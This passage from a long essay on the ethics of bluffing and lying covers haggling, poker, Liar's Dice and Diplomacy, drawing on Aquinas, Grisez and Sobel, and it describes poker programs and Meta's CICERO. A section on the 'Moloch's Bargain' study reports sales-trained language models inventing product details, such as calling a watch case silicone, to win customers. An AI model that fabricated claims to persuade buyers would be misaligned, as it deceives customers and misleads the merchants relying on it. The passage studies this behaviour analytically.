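A buyer can judge what a house is worth without knowing the lowest price the seller would take, since that price is not a flaw in the house. Carson's seller may therefore keep it to himself, as a general keeps his plan of campaign. He may ask for $90,000 and refuse to say whether he would take less. Saying that he would not take less is different, because it is false, and Aquinas made no exception for commerce. Aquinas also repeated Cicero's rule that a seller should not plant a sham bidder. Carson once saw a similar trick in a used-car showroom. The salesman walked over to a colleague, who then dialed a number. The phone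 on the salesman's desk rang, and he answered it and announced that a "Mr. Smith" had offered $3,500 for the car Carson wanted.

A defender of the $90,000 statement could argue, as with "not at home", that "my lowest price" commonly means "I am not offering less at the moment", which is true. This argument might work for two dealers who haggle every week. Sherwood, who thinks lying in business is as wrong as lying anywhere else, does not count it as a lie when a trader says with a smile that his children won't eat tonight unless you agree. But a buyer who has never haggled has no way to know the second meaning, and the seller who solemnly assures her that he can go no lower is relying on that.

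Grisez excused bluffing in games because nobody takes the moves as self-expression, but he was strict about bargaining. In Catholic Bridge's *Difficult Moral Questions*, he tells a real estate broker that lying "is common in negotiating and is always wrong". He forbids lying even to limit the other side's injustice, which rules out Carson's appeal to self-defense. His reasoning about games should also excuse ritual haggling in a bazaar, but not a bluff that the other person takes as sincere.

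Grisez did allow negotiators to withhold information on three conditions: no existing role or relationship obliges them to share it, they withhold it for an acceptable purpose, and they reasonably judge the deal fair. In his example, Cecilia decides to sell her successful pizza shop after learning that a large chain will soon build nearby. She answers every question truthfully, but nobody asks about competition and she doesn't mention it. Grisez thought her silence would be fair to a shrewd investor, who could discover the plan from public sources and absorb a bad year, but unfair to a hardworking young couple who had mortgaged the business to buy it and could lose everything.

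In another reply on Catholic Bridge, Grisez advised a union president whose members had voted for demands that the president thought would bankrupt the company. The president may report the vote and the threat of a strike, since both are real. If management asks whether the demands are in the workers' interests, he may answer that his personal views are irrelevant. Grisez wrote that honesty does not require him to state his own judgment, "only that you not lie about it".

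Cecilia's case also shows why following the rules of bargaining is not enough. When willing and reasonably matched players play poker without cheating, the winner is entitled to the pot. For a sale, Grisez also asked whether the terms were fair to this particular buyer, and Aquinas held that goods have a just price and that neither side should use deceit to get a better one.

### Programs that learn to sell

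Carr's executives knew when they were bluffing, but a company that trains a program to sell may not know what the program has learned to do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They told the models to write truthful sales pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and 20 simulated customers, played by an OpenAI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Afterward, the models wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and a stronger OpenAI model checked each pitch against the product description.

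| Model and training | Share of customers' choices won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After training on pitches and comments, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that appeared nowhere in the product description.

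El and Zou summarize the sales result as a 6.3 percent gain with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different versions of the training, and the 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. That is about three more misleading pitches in a thousand, which could be due to chance. Qwen's rate rose by more than half in relative terms, while its sales barely changed. The experiment gives stronger evidence of a broader rise in harmful content. El and Zou also trained the models to win simulated elections and attract attention on social media, and harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. In the elections, for example, Llama won 54.9 percent of choices after the fuller training, and its disinformation rate rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

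Human buyers also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. False claims can't explain most of that preference, because the checker had flagged fewer than 3 percent of the pitches. The result is evidence that training a model to please customers can make it more persuasive to people, but not that lying increased its sales.

The experiment most clearly weakens Carr's first premise, that bluffing is a known practice. Buyers know that sellers praise their goods and may discount a phrase like "high-quality materials", but they have no reason to discount a plain statement that a watch case is silicone. A merchant who had told the program to be truthful would not know that the program had made this up either, unless someone checked. Neither side can then expect the trick, let alone agree to it. Retraining may also change how the program behaves, so a buyer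 can't learn its habits as a card player learns those of the regulars.

Carr could not easily have defended the silicone claim, because he took the law to set the rules of business, and American law forbids deceptive sales practices. False statements about price limits are different, and there his premise might be truer of bargaining programs than it was of executives. Two companies could publish a rule that their programs guarantee statements about the goods but not statements about their own price limits. Under that rule, a program could call $90,000 its lowest price without vouching for it, but it could not call a plastic case silicone.

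## Bluffing without words: poker programs and the meaning of a bet

A program that sells watches makes claims in words, and what it says about a watch case is true or false. The strongest poker programs can only check, bet, call, raise or fold, yet they bluff often. Nobody wrote a rule telling them to bluff, and some of the best never studied a hand played by people. They bluff because a player who never bluffs earns less, as some simple arithmetic shows.

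### Why bluffing pays

Suppose again that Anna and Ben are playing for a pot of $100. All the shared cards are on the table. Anna is equally likely to hold a sure winner or a worthless hand, and Ben can't tell which she has. She can bet $100 or check, which means betting nothing. If she checks, they show their cards. If she bets, Ben can call or fold.

If Anna bets only her winning hands, Ben soon notices and folds to every bet. She collects the $100 when she has the winning hand and nothing otherwise, so she averages $50, the same as if the game had no betting.

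Now suppose that she also bets half of her worthless hands. In 100 deals she bets 50 winners and 25 bluffs, so one bet in three is a bluff. Ben risks $100 by calling, and he gains $200 (the pot and her bet) if he catches a bluff. On average, a call earns him:

1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0

Folding also earns him nothing, so calling is no better. But if he always folds, Anna can bluff more, and if he always calls, she can stop bluffing. His best policy is to call half the time. A bluff then earns her 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 100 = 0, the same as giving up, and a winning hand earns her 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 200 = 150. Since she has each kind of hand half the time, her average is $75.

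Any other rate of bluffing leaves her worse off once Ben adjusts to it:

| Share of worthless hands Anna bets | Ben's best reply | Anna's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always fold | $50 |
| One quarter | Always fold | $62.50 |
| One half | Calling and folding are equally good | $75 |
| Three quarters | Always call | $62.50 |
| All | Always call | $50 |

Game theorists call the middle row, with Ben calling half the time, a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Bluffing at Anna's rate in that row is called equilibrium bluffing. The rate depends on the size of the bet. If Anna bet $50 into the same pot, one in four of her bets should be a bluff, and Ben should call two times in three.

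The extra $25 comes from the winning hands, which Ben now has to call half the time because he can no longer be sure what a bet means. The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, gave two motives for bluffing. A player may want to seem strong when weak or, as here, may want opponents to suspect weakness when the hand is strong.

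### How a program finds the right rate

A program can arrive at these numbers by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. Most of the strongest poker programs have used a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. In outline:

1. Two copies of the program begin by choosing their actions at random.
2. After each round, the program works out what every other action would have earned against its opponent's current strategy. The shortfall is its regret for not having taken that action.
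3. It adds up these regrets over many rounds and chooses each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, ignoring actions that would have done worse.
4. It keeps an average of all the strategies it has used, and that average is the finished strategy.

The method is "counterfactual" because it values each decision as if the player had deliberately steered the game to that point.

In Anna's game, suppose the copy in Ben's seat folds too often. The other copy would have profited on average by bluffing with the worthless hands it gave up, so its regret for not bluffing grows and it bluffs more. The copy in Ben's seat then builds up regret for folding and calls more. The two strategies may swing back and forth for a long time, but their averages approach the middle row of the table. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) notes that a faster version, CFR+, is mathematically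 guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

Researchers check a program's strategy by measuring its exploitability, which *BluffJAX* (2026) defines as how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Random play has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck.

Full-sized poker is much harder to compute. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the tree of possible hands in two-player poker with no limit on bets has more than 10^164 points. Programs therefore treat similar situations alike, or work out a rough plan in advance and refine it during play.

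### Libratus, Pluribus and DeepNash

According to Pinheiro's *Poker AI* (2026), a program called Cepheus had "essentially solved" two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes by 2015. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University to play the no-limit game. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals at a Pittsburgh casino and won about $1.77 million in chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes). A strong professional usually wins about 5 per 100 hands. Li and colleagues put Libratus's computing time at more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on a single processor core.

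In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands, each against five professionals, it won an estimated 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck. The win was more surprising than the two-player result because, with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that its user will at least break even. Pluribus's basic strategy took only about 12,400 core-hours to compute.

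DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. It learned entirely by self-play. On an online platform, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert human players and ranked among the top three. In one game, it chased a high-ranking piece with a low-ranking scout. Its opponent mistook the scout for the strongest piece on the board, sent out a spy, the only piece that could ambush the strongest one, and lost the spy. The players exchanged no words, and the scout made only moves that were legal for a scout.

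### Language models at the table

Since at least 2023, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models at poker. These models were trained on a great deal of writing about bluffing, but that has not made them good at it. *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*, published by tbreak, reported that many of the nine models in a five-day tournament struggled with bluffing.

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test against their company's own program, trained by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands. Every model lost over its 5,000 hands. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after a correction for luck, while GPT-4 lost 136. A player who folded at every opportunity would have lost about 65.

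GPT-5.3's main weakness was predictability. When an opponent opened with a raise, it re-raised with only its best hands, so an observant opponent would know what it held. Anna makes the same mistake when she bets only winners. Li and colleagues then gave models a library of expert advice matched to each situation. In their test, GPT-5.5's loss to the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 17.0 to 8.7.

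The difficulty is partly that language models are poor at acting randomly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six of them on a simple guessing game in which each player must be unpredictable. An opponent who had studied GPT-6 Luna's habits could earn 23.6 percent more than at equilibrium. When the model could use a randomizer, the gain fell to 3.7 percent, indistinguishable from zero.

Skill at bluffing with bets also seems to differ from skill at deceiving in words. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of poker against one another, with no way to talk. GPT-5.2 came first. The models also played Werewolf, in which a hidden minority must talk the others out of suspecting it. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the two best at Werewolf, as both deceiver and detective, but it lost money at poker. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*,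 Kelly (2026) likewise presented poker as a test of "quantifying uncertainty" and Werewolf as the test of deception.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has bluffed, because a player who bets a bad hand by mistake leaves the same record as one who does it on purpose. *Poker Arena* (2026) tries to separate the two by having another model read the player's written reasoning and judge whether it meant to bluff. That reasoning may be a poor guide. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three small models play simple games, including two kinds of poker, and asked them separately what they thought the opponent held. The models' moves fitted their stated beliefs only 39 to 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 36 to 38 percent. What a program's bet means is a separate question from whether the program can intend a bluff, and it is easier to answer for a human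 player.

### Does a bet mean "my hand is strong"?

If a large bet asserts that the bettor's hand is strong, then Anna lies whenever she bluffs, because she asserts something she knows is false in order to deceive Ben. Augustine and Aquinas would both condemn her unless the rules of the game release her from vouching for the assertion. If a bet asserts nothing, she does not need the rules to release her.

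The case for treating a bet as an assertion starts with Augustine, who says that a man can lie "by signs of whatever kind". *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010) quotes the passage at length. Aquinas agreed that deeds can be signs. Poker players talk as if bets were signs too. They say that a raise "represents" a flush, and they criticize a bluff for telling a story that doesn't add up. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel calls a bet "an indirect statement about the quality of one's hand", which sounds much like the indirect assertions that Brower counts as lies.

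The opposing view is that a bet is only a move with a price. Anna puts in $100, and Ben must match it or give up the pot. The rules don't make this a report about her cards, and good players don't use it as one. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains that a player at equilibrium may bet a weak hand, because some of the bets need to be bluffs, and may check a stronger one. Anna's bets can always be translated as "you must pay $100 to see my cards", but anyone who translated them as "my hand is strong" would be wrong one time in three.

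Anna's wishes are also a reason not to translate her bet as "I am strong". She wants Ben to think she is strong and fold when she is bluffing, but to think she is weak and call when she has the winning hand. If the bet meant "I am strong", then whenever she held good cards she would be telling Ben the truth and hoping he disbelieved it. She makes the same bet in both cases and leaves him to guess why. She isn't telling him anything by Grice's test, because the bluff works best if he does not see that she wants to convince him.

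Unlike a poker bet, a bid in contract bridge has an agreed meaning. Partners use bids to describe their hands to each other, and they must explain the code to their opponents if asked. A player who bids a suit he doesn't have therefore signifies something false, as Anna does when she calls a cockroach a frog. The laws of bridge allow this as long as his partner has no more reason to expect it than his opponents do, so he can appeal to the rules in his defense.

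A strict reader of Aquinas could still reply that a real bet may falsely signify confidence, since Aquinas thought that good works done for applause can falsely signify a good intention. But a bet naturally shows only that the player is trying to win the pot and will risk $100 to do it, and both are true of Anna when she bluffs. Her cards are not an intention, and she has merely kept them hidden. She really is betting, which puts her in a better position than Joshua's men, who pretended to run for their lives.

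### Deceived, but not lied to

Sobel's definitions help separate what Anna does to Ben from what she tells him. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning conflicts with what the sender believes. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A bluff is a deceptive action that the player would not have chosen if the opponent had known everything.

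Suppose Anna has a worthless hand and bluffs at the equilibrium rate. Before she acts, Ben thinks there is a 1/2 chance that her hand is worthless. If she checks, he can be certain that it is, because she always bets her winners. If she bets, he lowers his estimate to 1/3. Her bet is deceptive because it moves him away from the truth, when a check would have led him to it. It is also a bluff, since she would not bet if he could see her cards. But it is not a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning for her cards to contradict. Sobel reaches the same conclusion about a military feint, in which a commander sends forces to one front to draw the enemy away from another.

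Sobel finds deception even when Ben plays perfectly and knows exactly how often Anna bluffs, but his definition is broad enough to include a person who tells only part of the truth when she could have told all of it. The finding is therefore less damaging to Anna than it may seem. Aquinas would call much of that deception concealment, and he could say of the bet, as he did of the ambush, that it misleads without being a fraud.

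The arithmetic supports his view. If Anna never bluffed, every bet would reveal a winning hand. Wang and colleagues describe mixing actions as a way of "controlling information leakage", and at equilibrium her whole profit from bluffing comes from keeping her good hands hidden. If Ben is timid and folds 70 percent of the time, she can also profit from the bluffs themselves, each of which earns her 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 on average. She is then exploiting his mistake more directly, but she asserts no more by betting than she did before.

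### The logic of Liar's Dice

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues make a bolder claim about bluffing in spoken announcements. They study a simplified version of Liar's Dice. Two players stake a euro each, and one of them secretly tosses a coin. If she says "tails", she loses her euro. If she says "heads", she adds another euro, and her opponent must either give up or add a euro and look at the coin. If he looks, she wins if it is heads.

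At equilibrium she says "heads" on every head and on one tail in three, and he challenges two times in three. These are the same rates as for a $50 bet into a $100 pot. She gains a third of a euro per game on average. If she never lied, he would learn to give up whenever she said "heads", and she would only break even.

The researchers then model what each player believes. In ordinary conversation, people expect the truth, so a successful lie gives them a false belief. In the game, the opponent knows that "heads" may be a bluff, so in their model hearing it doesn't change his beliefs. They conclude that she has lied by Augustine's definition but misled nobody.

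That goes too far, as they partly admit in their closing discussion. After hearing the announcement, a rational opponent should raise his estimate of the chance of heads from 1/2 to 3/4, because three out of four announcements of "heads" are true. If the coin is actually tails, the announcement has moved him toward a mistake, as intended, even though he is still uncertain.

Proof that nobody was misled would not show that she told the truth, since neither Augustine nor Aquinas thought that a statement has to deceive someone to be a lie. The equilibrium also doesn't show whether she asserted anything, because the payoffs and best strategies would be the same if she pushed her extra euro forward in silence. The difference between the two versions is the word "heads", which has a meaning outside the game.

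### "I have aces"

Some bluffs therefore count as concealment on any of the Catholic views. A player may check a strong hand, bet a weak one, vary the size of her bets or choose among them at random, all with a blank face. These are real moves that assert nothing. They are also the only bluffs available to a program that can't speak. An acted sigh is more doubtful, and so is a pause that a program's designers added to imitate human hesitation. Those who defend such tricks need Cajetan's argument about feigned deeds, or the players' shared understanding that nobody should trust a sigh or a pause.

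Suppose instead that Anna bets $100 and says "I have aces" when she has nothing. Her sentence has an accepted meaning, and she knows it is false. By Sobel's definition she has lied, whether or not Ben believes her, and Aquinas would agree. Austriaco might excuse her if the custom of the table makes such remarks part of the game, but only because she would then not be asserting that she has aces. No Catholic view treats the remark as mere silence about her cards.

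Table talk also differs from a bet because it costs nothing. A bet puts money at risk, so even a perfect opponent has to take it seriously. Sobel discusses a model by the economist Vincent Crawford in which a player announces a plan before a game that one side must lose. Fully rational listeners ignore the announcement, so it may be a lie but it deceives nobody. It helps the player only if some listeners take people at their word. Similarly, "I have aces" should earn Anna nothing from an expert. It earns her money from a newcomer who thinks she might mean it, and he is the player least likely to know of any custom that excuses her.

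Programs can now make such remarks. In *Una mesa de póker con GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini y Grok*, Alvy describes a table where language models chat while trying to bluff one another. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which the evil team must invent a convincing story. A designer who wants a poker program to bluff without saying anything false can leave out the chat, as Game Arena did, and this should not weaken the program against expert opponents.

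## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

Most talk in Diplomacy is about moves that nobody has made yet, whereas a poker player who says "I have aces" is talking about cards she already holds. When the English player tells the French player, "I will support you into Belgium", neither of them can check the claim until everyone reveals their orders. If the support never comes, the English player has an excuse that the poker player lacks. The expert player Birsan uses it as a subtitle in the essay *Diplomacy*: "it was true at the time I said it!"

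It may well have been true. But the excuse answers only the charge of lying, and the French player may have a different complaint.

### Lying now and failing later

Lying and breaking faith can occur separately, as they can under a flag of truce. In *Lying*, Aquinas accordingly calls a man who promises sincerely and then changes his mind unfaithful, but not a liar. If the English player's offer of support was a promise, there are four possibilities:

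| | Sends the support | Withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Meant the offer when he made it | No wrong | Unfaithful, but no lie |
| Did not mean it | A lie, though the ally gets his help | A lie, and unfaithful |

The agreements that CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, made and broke need the same sorting.

In New Advent's *Vows*, another question of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that a man who intends to help his neighbor does not bind himself to do it unless he promises. A promise directs what he himself will do for the neighbor, as a command directs what other people will do. A promise to another person requires words or other outward signs, because only God can see an unspoken one. Aquinas bases the duty to keep promises on natural law. His article on ambushes forbids breaking faith even with an enemy in war, so a promise to a rival in a board game is presumably binding too.

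Aquinas allows two excuses for breaking a promise. A man who promised something clearly unlawful sinned in promising it and does well to change his mind. A man may also be excused if the people or circumstances have changed. Aquinas cites the Roman philosopher Seneca, who thought a promise binds only if everything stays the same, and St. Paul, who said he would return to Corinth but met obstacles.

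The second excuse needs limits, because a Diplomacy position changes every turn. If a Russian attack drives the English fleet out of the North Sea, the fleet cannot support a move into Belgium, and the English player is not to blame. If the French player leaves his ports unguarded because he trusts the English player, the position has also changed, but the English player could have foreseen this, and the promise was meant to make it safe for the French player to leave them unguarded.

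Munro (2006), in *Applying the Way of the Owl*, defends lying as a legitimate part of the game and raises a harder case, in which a player offers two others support into the same supply center. The player could still keep either promise until the deadline, so Munro asks whether the offers were lies when he made them or only afterward. The deadline makes no difference under Aquinas's definition. If the player has already chosen whom to help, he has lied to the other, and if he hasn't chosen, he has lied to both by claiming a decision he has not made, when he could truthfully have said that he might support them.

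Such double offers are not unusual. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, Calhamer (1975) reports that some players make agreements with everyone before the first move and decide which to keep when they write their orders.

### Is it a promise at all?

The English player may answer that he never promised anything. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) lets players say anything they wish while negotiating, and states that discussions and written agreements "do not bind a player to anything he or she may say". Calhamer, who invented the game, likewise says that "nothing said is binding".

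Perhaps, then, nobody in Diplomacy makes promises, and "I will support you into Belgium" only states a plan or an offer. Grotius, in *On Promises*, a chapter of his book on war and peace, distinguishes three ways of speaking about the future. A man may say what he now intends, which he must do sincerely, though he may later change his mind. He may bind himself without giving the other person a right to hold him to it, or he may give that right as well. Players who accept the rulebook have announced in advance that they are only saying what they intend. Aquinas writes that a vow obliges because its maker wills to be obliged. If the same is true of promises between people, someone who has openly said that he is not binding himself is not bound. Enemies who raise a white flag have made no such announcement, so Aquinas can condemn a false truce without condemning a broken alliance in Diplomacy.

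This account is hard to defend when a French player asks, "Is that just your plan, or do you promise? If you change your mind, I lose Paris," and the English player answers, "I promise." He could have called it a plan, but he chose not to. Anyone who still calls his statement only a forecast has to explain why two people who both want a binding promise cannot make one.

The rulebook's vocabulary also suggests that players make promises. It describes Diplomacy as a game of "promises kept, and promises broken". In one of its examples, a Russian player tells the German player that he will move out of Prussia, then orders his army to stay, and the rulebook says that he "lied". So "do not bind" might mean only that no referee will enforce a promise. The law treats many promises this way. An objector in *Vows* points out that, under Roman law, a simple promise to another person is not binding.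 Aquinas answers that civil obligation requires further conditions, but natural law still obliges the man to keep his promise. Grotius observes that civil law does not enforce some naturally binding agreements, to discourage lawsuits.

However, if breaking a promise is wrong even though the rules don't enforce promises, an honest player may have to help his ally win. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centers. Suppose the French player has 17, and the English player promises to support his move into Belgium, then notices that Belgium would be the eighteenth. The English player can hardly plead changed circumstances, since he could have counted the centers first. A strict moralist might tell him to keep his word even though he will lose, and to promise less in future games.

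A greater difficulty is that many players object to making agreements enforceable. A lender who cannot rely on the courts welcomes any honest security. But Johnson, in *Unethical Practices in FtF Diplomacy*, a 1969 article on face-to-face play, refuses on principle to let an ally watch him write his orders. If the practice spread, he argues, any player who declined would be admitting to a double-cross, and the game would be ruined. He also foresees a player showing his ally one set of orders and reading out another. Besides avoiding a referee, players like Johnson want to stay free to break agreements. They do accept retaliation on the board, which can be effective. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* reports that breaking contracts became much less profitable when programs punished others for it.

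Perhaps players do make promises, but on the shared understanding that either side may withdraw. Aquinas allows that a person can bind himself by a vow "under a certain condition", and a promise to an ally could be conditional too. This would explain how players can take alliances seriously and still, as Munro recommends, forgive an ally who ends one.

But suppose the English player silently withdraws his promise as he writes his orders. If he may do this for any reason, the promise never bound him and was only a prediction of what he would do. If he must give notice, almost every betrayal breaks the promise, because betrayals work by surprise. Birsan suggests assuring the victim at the start of the negotiation and announcing a change of mind just before the deadline, when the victim has no time to find other allies. That is hardly fair notice, and if the player planned it from the start,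 his first assurance was a lie.

The condition is more plausible if it lets a player withdraw only when the game gives him a good reason. Calhamer advises players to "stab when necessary, but not frivolously". He means this mainly as strategic advice, but it could also serve as a standard for keeping promises. Under that standard, an English player could abandon France to stop a French victory without breaking his promise, but he could not do so for a bribe.

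The view that players only state their plans seems the most convincing for ordinary negotiations. It fits the literal meaning of the rulebook's sentence and explains why Johnson would not show his orders. The player who insists on "I promise" is an exception, but his case does not make every agreed move a promise.

This view only partly defends a betrayer, because a statement of intention can itself be a lie. The rulebook's sentence allows the English player to change his mind later, but it does not cover misstating what he intends now. If he has already decided to attack, he has to rely on the permission to say anything, or on Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, which call lying in negotiations "part of the game". Austriaco could then say that the false offer asserts nothing, as he does of invented definitions in Balderdash, but Skalko would still call it a lie.

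Renegade also reminds players that they are "role playing" as great powers, which makes them sound like actors. Birsan advises a player to say that he lied to England, never that he lied to the person playing England. This may save a friendship, but a lie in Diplomacy, unlike an actor's lines, can deceive the other player into leaving Paris undefended.

### How often players lie

Diplomacy players seem to lie much less than the game's reputation suggests. For the 2020 study *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues recruited players, from beginners to tournament veterans, for 12 online games. The players wrote to one another through a bot, which delivered each message only after the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether he believed it. The researchers gave the players a definition of lying close to Augustine's. Everyone who finished a game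 earned at least $40, with bonuses of $24 for winning and $10 for the most successful lies.

The players sent 17,289 messages and marked about 5 percent of them as lies. In one of these, the Italian player assured the German player, "I have a reputation in this hobby for being sincere." The German player believed it, and the Italian player was soon under attack anyway. In another exchange, an Italian player who was too strong to contain told each of the four other remaining players that he would accept a five-way draw. They believed him, and he eliminated Austria.

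Recipients were poor at spotting lies. In two games that the researchers set aside for testing, senders marked 207 of 2,475 messages as lies, and recipients caught 42 of them, or about one in five. The paper says that people spotted 88.3 percent of lies, but that figure matches the share of all messages, true and false, that they judged correctly. A player who believed every message would have done slightly better, at 91.6 percent. The paper's scores also imply that only about a quarter of the messages recipients took for lies were lies.

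These figures count lies, not broken agreements. If a player sincerely offered support on Monday and attacked on Wednesday, his message still counted as true. The figures may also overstate lying in Aquinas's sense, because the researchers treated strategic omissions as deception and told players to mark a long message as a lie if any part of it was. Birsan claims that the best players tell few lies and stab one another even less often than people expect. The study's results fit the first half of this claim, at least for players of mixed ability, but cannot test the second.

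The results also weaken the comparison with party games. In Cockroach Poker, Ben gives little weight to Anna's claim that a card is a frog. Diplomacy players also know that anyone may be lying, but they believed about 96 percent of what they read and planned their moves around it in the nine games for which Peskov and colleagues give full counts. A defender of the liar can reply that the rules, not other players' trust, determine whether a player has vouched for his words. That is a fair reply, but a false offer of support is still much closer to an ordinary lie than a false claim about a card is.

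### Oaths, side deals and beginners

Some players seek assurances outside the game that its rules do not provide. In the blog post *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, Yvain describes playing Italy in a version of the game set across Europe and Asia. He asked a religious friend, who was playing India, to swear "in the name of God and your sacred honor" not to attack him. The friend swore and kept his word, so both could send their forces elsewhere. One reader was amazed that the oath counted for anything, since God would surely know that only a character in a game had sworn it.

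Aquinas would not have accepted this excuse. In New Advent's *Perjury*, he says that someone who swears falsely in fun is in a way even more irreverent than other perjurers and is not excused from mortal sin. To swear is to call God as a witness, and although the players may have agreed to let one another lie, God was not party to that agreement. Even a sincere oath was doubtful, since the Catholic Treasury Network, summarizing Aquinas, calls it irreverent to make God a witness in trifling matters. The friend would have done better not to swear, but once he had sworn, he was right to keep the oath.

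A pledge on one's honor alone does not involve God, but it can still rely on trust from outside the game. Yvain asked for the pledge because he knew how seriously his friend took pledges in ordinary life. His friend would have abused that trust by breaking his word, just as Anna would if she put down her cards, asked Ben to believe her this once, and then lied. Such a pledge means less in a group where everyone swears on their honor every turn. In the study by Peskov and colleagues, words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" were signs that a message was a lie.

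Players sometimes object to a promise because the parties keep it. Agar's *Meta-Gaming and Diplomacy* describes the Karma League of the early 1970s, whose members guaranteed never to break agreements with one another in any game. Membership was secret until other players, who condemned the league, infiltrated it and published the names. Agar objects to such arrangements because everyone should start with the same chance of winning, which is close to the moralists' demand for equality between players. The European Diplomacy Association's ethics oath forbids trading favors between games. webDiplomacy, which hosts online games, allows lying but bans deals based on anything outside the game.

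Suppose the English player helped the French player win last month's game in return for help in this month's. The rulebook doesn't release the French player from this debt, because it covers negotiations within a game, not bargains across games. If their group bans such bargains, the promise was unfair to the other five players, and Aquinas's first excuse applies. The French player was wrong to make the promise and should now break it. If the group allows them, he has made an ordinary promise and should keep it.

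Groups differ on whether players may use incentives from outside the game, and players may not find out what their group allows until someone complains. Agar reports that British players who competed by post tolerated small bribes, usually of beer. Yvain won a game after he and a friend swore a permanent alliance in a separate medieval role-playing game, where they would have lost their lands and titles for breaking it. Some people accused him of cheating.

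A friend who has misunderstood the rules needs more protection than any of these players. Suppose he has skimmed the rulebook and assumes that allies must keep their agreements. An English player who knows this and offers him support into Belgium cannot tell himself that he is only stating a plan, because he knows that his friend hears a promise and is letting him rely on it. He owes his friend either the support or an explanation while the friend can still change his orders.

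Inexperience alone does not create this duty. Calhamer suggests testing unknown opponents by putting a small flaw in every offer of alliance, since a player who does not point it out is probably inexperienced and open to attack. This is fair play against someone who reads the map badly, but only if he knows that his allies may turn on him.

Alicorn, a commenter on Yvain's post, assumes that Diplomacy players have given up their right to complete honesty unless they agreed otherwise beforehand. But she would not lie to anyone she had reason to think had not given it up. If a player announced during the game that he wanted to keep that right, she would respect it, if necessary by leaving the game. This is kinder than Strudler's view of Puritanical Paolo, who had to put up with lies at poker even though he refused to consent to them. Paolo and Alicorn's objector both know what game they are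 playing. Someone can inform the friend who does not by reading the rulebook's sentence aloud before the first negotiation.

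## CICERO: a Diplomacy program meant to be honest

In August 2022 Meta entered CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. The program negotiated with people in ordinary English, and its designers tried to keep it honest by making each message match the moves it was planning at the time. By Aquinas's definition, a person who kept this rule would never lie about his plans, though he could change them a minute later and break his word.

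### From a plan to a message

CICERO combines a language model, which writes the messages, with a planner, which chooses the moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain how the two fit together. Suppose CICERO is playing France and is about to write to England:

1. It predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far, if they play like the people in its training data.
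2. It adjusts these predictions with an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want to do well but do not stray too far from how people usually play.
3. It chooses the move that should do best against the other players' predicted moves.
4. It fixes an intent, which consists of its own planned move and the move it would like England to make, chosen from those England is likely to accept.
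5. The language model writes several possible messages to fit the intent. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, for example, a message might ask for support there.
6. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent, or would hurt CICERO's position by giving too much away.
7. After every message it sends or receives, it plans again. When time runs out, it plays its latest plan.

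"Intent" is a technical name here, and does not mean that the program intends anything in the moral sense.

The second step protects CICERO from liars. A player who says he will retreat usually does, so a program that only imitated human habits would be easy to fool. For each player, piKL takes the expected value of a way of playing and subtracts a penalty for departing from human habits. The heavier the penalty, the closer the predictions stay to those habits and the less they depend on expected value. If attacking has a much higher expected value for a player than retreating, CICERO gives more weight to the chance of an attack, whatever the player has said.

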